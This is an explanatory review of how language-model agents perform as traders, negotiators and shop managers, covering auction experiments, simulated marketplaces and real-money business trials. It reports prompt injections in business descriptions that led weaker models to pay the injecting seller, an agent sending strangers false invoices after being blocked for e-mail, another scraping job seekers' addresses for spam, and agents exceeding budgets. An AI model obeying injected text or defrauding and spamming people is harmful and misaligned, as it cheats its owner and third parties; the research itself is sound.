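Language-model agents can search, haggle and close deals on their own. But they miss many profitable trades, tend to accept the first offer, and often get worse terms when the other side uses a better language model. Few of these problems could arise in the early models, whose agents had fixed goals and simple decision rules.

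### Why random bids can be enough

Miller and Drexler's evidence that simple programs could trade came from laboratory double auctions, where both buyers and sellers make offers. The economist Vernon Smith published the classic experiments in 1962. In one of his designs, 11 buyers value one unit of a good at different amounts, from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and 11 sellers have costs at the same levels. Each trader knows only their own figure. At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, and their gains total $7.50, the most this market can produce. Smith's human subjects got close to the $2.00 price within a few rounds.

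Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that had no memory and no strategy. Each buyer bid a random amount up to its own value, and each seller asked for a random amount above its own cost. These traders captured close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, but random traders without those limits did not.

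To see why the limits help, suppose a seller asks for 3, and two buyers value the good at 10 and 4. The first buyer's random bids reach 3 on 70 per cent of its turns, and the second buyer's on 25 per cent. If turns come at random, the buyer who values the good more gets it about three times in four. If the seller asks for more than 4, only the first buyer can accept.

This result appeared five years after Miller and Drexler's paper and strengthened their argument. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes from the result that a market's performance depends mostly on its structure, and adds that rules matter even more when the traders are software with hidden strategies. But random traders need many chances to bid. When *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* dropped the assumption that they could keep drawing new offers, the ban on losing trades was no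 longer enough to make the double auction efficient. Learning then raised efficiency sharply, although it had slightly reduced efficiency when traders had repeated chances.

### Language-model traders in the same auction

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's experiment with 22 language-model agents. They ran each model ten times, for five rounds of up to 300 turns. In the last round, the results were:

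| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread of prices around $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

The GPT-5.4 agents bargained too hard. They often improved on the standing offer by a single cent. At that rate, closing a one-dollar gap takes 100 of the 300 turns. In the fourth round they captured only 36 per cent of the gains. A random bidder never holds out for a better price, so sooner or later it bids enough. Gode and Sunder used different markets, so the comparison is rough, but it seems strategic skill can do harm when every trader uses it to wait for the others to give in. The smallest model did best, although Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. They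 also point out that a high price is weaker evidence of collusion if these agents miss the competitive price anyway.

Other market rules can help. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four buyers and four sellers the same values and costs under five sets of rules. The table shows the percentage of possible gains they captured:

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
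|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92 | 98 | 64 | 100 | 89 |
| Double auction | 80 | 89 | 81 | 35 | 72 |
| Sellers post prices | 68 | 75 | 55 | 68 | 67 |
| Buyers post prices | 68 | 86 | 51 | 60 | 66 |
| Bargaining in pairs | 54 | 57 | 33 | 81 | 56 |

In the call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, so the agents only have to state a reasonable price. In the double auction, they also have to decide when to accept an offer. Each agent here had only one turn per period, so it could not return to a trade it had missed.

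Random pairing partly explains the low score for bargaining. With these values and costs, random pairs would capture only 84 per cent of the possible gains on average, even if every pair that could profit reached a deal. Gemini's 81 per cent is therefore close to the most that could be expected. When one side posted prices, the other side got most of the gains. Buyers got 84 per cent of them when sellers posted prices, and 14 per cent when buyers posted them.

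These results support the idea that rules account for much of how well a market performs. They weaken the more specific inference from the double auction, because a trader more sophisticated than a random bidder doesn't necessarily trade better.

### Finding a seller

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which traders have to find a suitable product, unlike traders in a laboratory auction. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent had a request for one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, along with the items' average total price. Each business's agent had that business's menu, prices and features. The customer's agent could search, ask questions and pay, and the business's agent could answer and send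 a priced proposal.

A purchase satisfied a customer only if it met every requirement. The customer's gain was

value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if everything matched and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose the items average $20 in total, so that the value is $40. Paying $18 at a suitable restaurant gains the customer $22, but paying $18 at one without outdoor seating loses the whole $18. Welfare is the sum of these gains over all customers.

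Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules that were given certain information. One rule picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored features. Agents running on the commercial models beat this rule even when they had to write their own searches, so their questions to businesses were useful. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare.

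More options made the agents' choices worse. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, welfare fell by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that did not improve its choices. Bansal and colleagues suspect that when an agent talks to unsuitable businesses, its working memory fills with irrelevant text and it receives poor proposals early.

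Agents usually accept the first proposal they receive and hardly ever the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, but the first proposal still won 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. The order of search results made little difference to the stronger models. Where agents favour the first proposal, a business gains more by replying faster than by cutting its price. The 1980 Contract Net partly protected against this, since each announcement set a deadline for bids and the manager could compare those that had arrived.

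Some businesses in the simulation put invented awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about rivals or prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that used an injection. Invented awards and reviews also worked on the two open models.

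All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The simulated market also had no history, so a cheated customer could not avoid the same business next time or warn anyone else, and reputation could have no effect.

### Do weaker models get worse deals?

More capable models usually get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the estimated wholesale price, and only the buyer received its budget. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles, and GPT-3.5 got the worst. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, larger versions got better deals.

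The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) also suggests that the side holding what the other wants has more influence on the outcome. In 1,049 games where one agent asked another for resources, how often a model refused on the first turn predicted how much it gave away in total, even in different games.

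Buyers with larger budgets settled for smaller discounts, despite instructions to get the lowest price. This doesn't happen in a second-price auction, where a winner's own high limit never raises the price it pays. In a negotiation, an owner might do better to give the agent a limit below the true one, at the risk of losing a worthwhile deal.

Some of Zhu and colleagues' buyer agents spent more than their budgets, and some of their seller agents accepted less than the wholesale price. Gode and Sunder's program prevented its random traders from breaking such limits. A budget in a language model's prompt is only an instruction, which the model can fail to follow. AP2's mandates come closer to Gode and Sunder's constraint, because they let others check a payment against the owner's limits.

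Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal models in a market for people's actual belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded for them without supervision. The company ran the market four times and carried out the trades from one run, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

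An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales.

People barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and strangers might bargain harder.

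The more capable model does not always get the better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining between companies in a supply chain. Within one family of models, the more capable one got more whether it was buying or selling. Unequal pairs always reached a deal and captured 97 per cent of the possible gains, but the weaker side got a smaller share. Differences in capability changed the split by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 40 for differences in patience. Between models from different developers, the more capable one did not reliably get more.

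Better-informed agents can even do worse than their counterparts. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), when only the buyer or only the seller was fully informed, the other side gained more. When the seller was the informed side, the gap was 41 per cent of the amount at stake with Claude Opus 4.7 and 19 per cent with GPT-5.5. In most economic models of bargaining, knowing more than the other side is an advantage. The informed agents may have done worse because they aimed for a fair split or revealed too much, while the uninformed ones started from more extreme offers.

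### Running a business

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers quickly but lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a procedure requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare, and Anthropic credits much of the improvement to such procedures. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the executive approved eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied and tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of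 its weaknesses.

Customers could still exploit the shop. Claudius and its chief executive agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance before an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". When someone suggested changing this to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused naming the executive with choosing one and announced that staff had elected a colleague named Mihir to run the business.

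Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026, a Gemini agent called Mona began running a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May Mona had spent over $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was on setup, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory, which caused it to lose track of earlier orders. Luna, the AI manager of a shop in San Francisco, had a similar lapse. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the policy it wrote.

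Newer models have not yet fixed this. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had three leading models each invent and run five online businesses, starting on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000 and no human help, writes Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
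| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The model that sold nothing ranked first because it spent the least, so the ranking favors caution. Many new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours. Still, models have done much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models manage a simulated vending-machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515. But that test supplies the business, while models in the real-money trial had to think of one and find customers.

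A looser trial had worse results. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. After providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too much e-mail, it sent strangers invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the agents' false invoices, which totalled $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

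### What the early models left out

In the Xerox and IBM models, agents responded to payoffs and prices and could not be persuaded. Huberman and Hogg's agents misjudged payoffs, but their errors were random, not chosen by another agent. A business that invents an award chooses the buyer's error and profits from it. Miller and Drexler came closest to this problem, because they expected objects to lie and proposed scepticism and reputation services as remedies. Those remedies suit an invented award, which somebody can check, but are less useful against an appeal to sympathy. One agent in *Project Deal* posed as a weary cowboy who needed a bicycle to turn his life around, and negotiated the price down from $75 to $65. The persona may not have affected the price, but a reputation service would have had little to check. The old laboratory auctions avoided the problem by letting traders exchange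 only numbers, as call markets still do.

Waldspurger and colleagues worried that uniform programs could threaten stability, but a bias shared by every copy of a model can also decide which sellers make the sales. If 100 buyers misjudge offers independently, their mistakes partly cancel and the better seller still does better overall. If all 100 prefer the first offer, the fastest seller gets nearly all the business, and adding more buyers with the same bias doesn't change that. Miller and Drexler expected competition to weed out programs with poor business agents, and Hogg and Huberman's reward mechanism spreads whatever strategy works best. Both mechanisms work only if a better alternative exists, and every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first offer. A model also supervises a copy of itself poorly, as the chief executive in *Project Vend* showed.

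The IBM group did find inequality between agents. Greenwald and Kephart's fast repricer earned about three times as much as its slower rivals. But a seller in their model could see its profit, whereas the owner of a weak negotiating agent never sees the price a better one would have got. Miller and Drexler's shared business agents would partly address this inequality, since even a simple program could hire a good negotiator. People can now do much the same by renting a better model. Saving $2.45 on a $20 purchase would easily pay for a few cents of extra conversation, but owners who can't tell the difference have little reason to switch. If both sides of a deal switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects measured in *Project Deal* would almost cancel, and the price would change by only about 23 cents. Owners might then keep paying for better models just to avoid falling behind, much as in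 the repricing arms race that Greenwald and Kephart expected.

The early work mostly assumed that an agent serves its owner. When Miller and Drexler warned that strangers' programs would have opposed interests, they meant the interests of the people who wrote the programs. Economists have long studied employees and managers who put their own interests first, but a language-model agent can fail its owner without gaining anything. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave bad discounts because it had been trained to be helpful and so treated customers as a friend would. Qwen made the opposite mistake, following the instruction to make money in a way that could have gotten its owner taken to court.

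The closest early case is Eurisko's parasitic heuristic, which earned the highest score without doing useful work. To prevent this, Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that programs could spend but not create. A fixed budget would limit what Claudius could give away, but it would not have prevented the false invoices, because they cost almost nothing to send and any loss would have fallen on the strangers who paid them.
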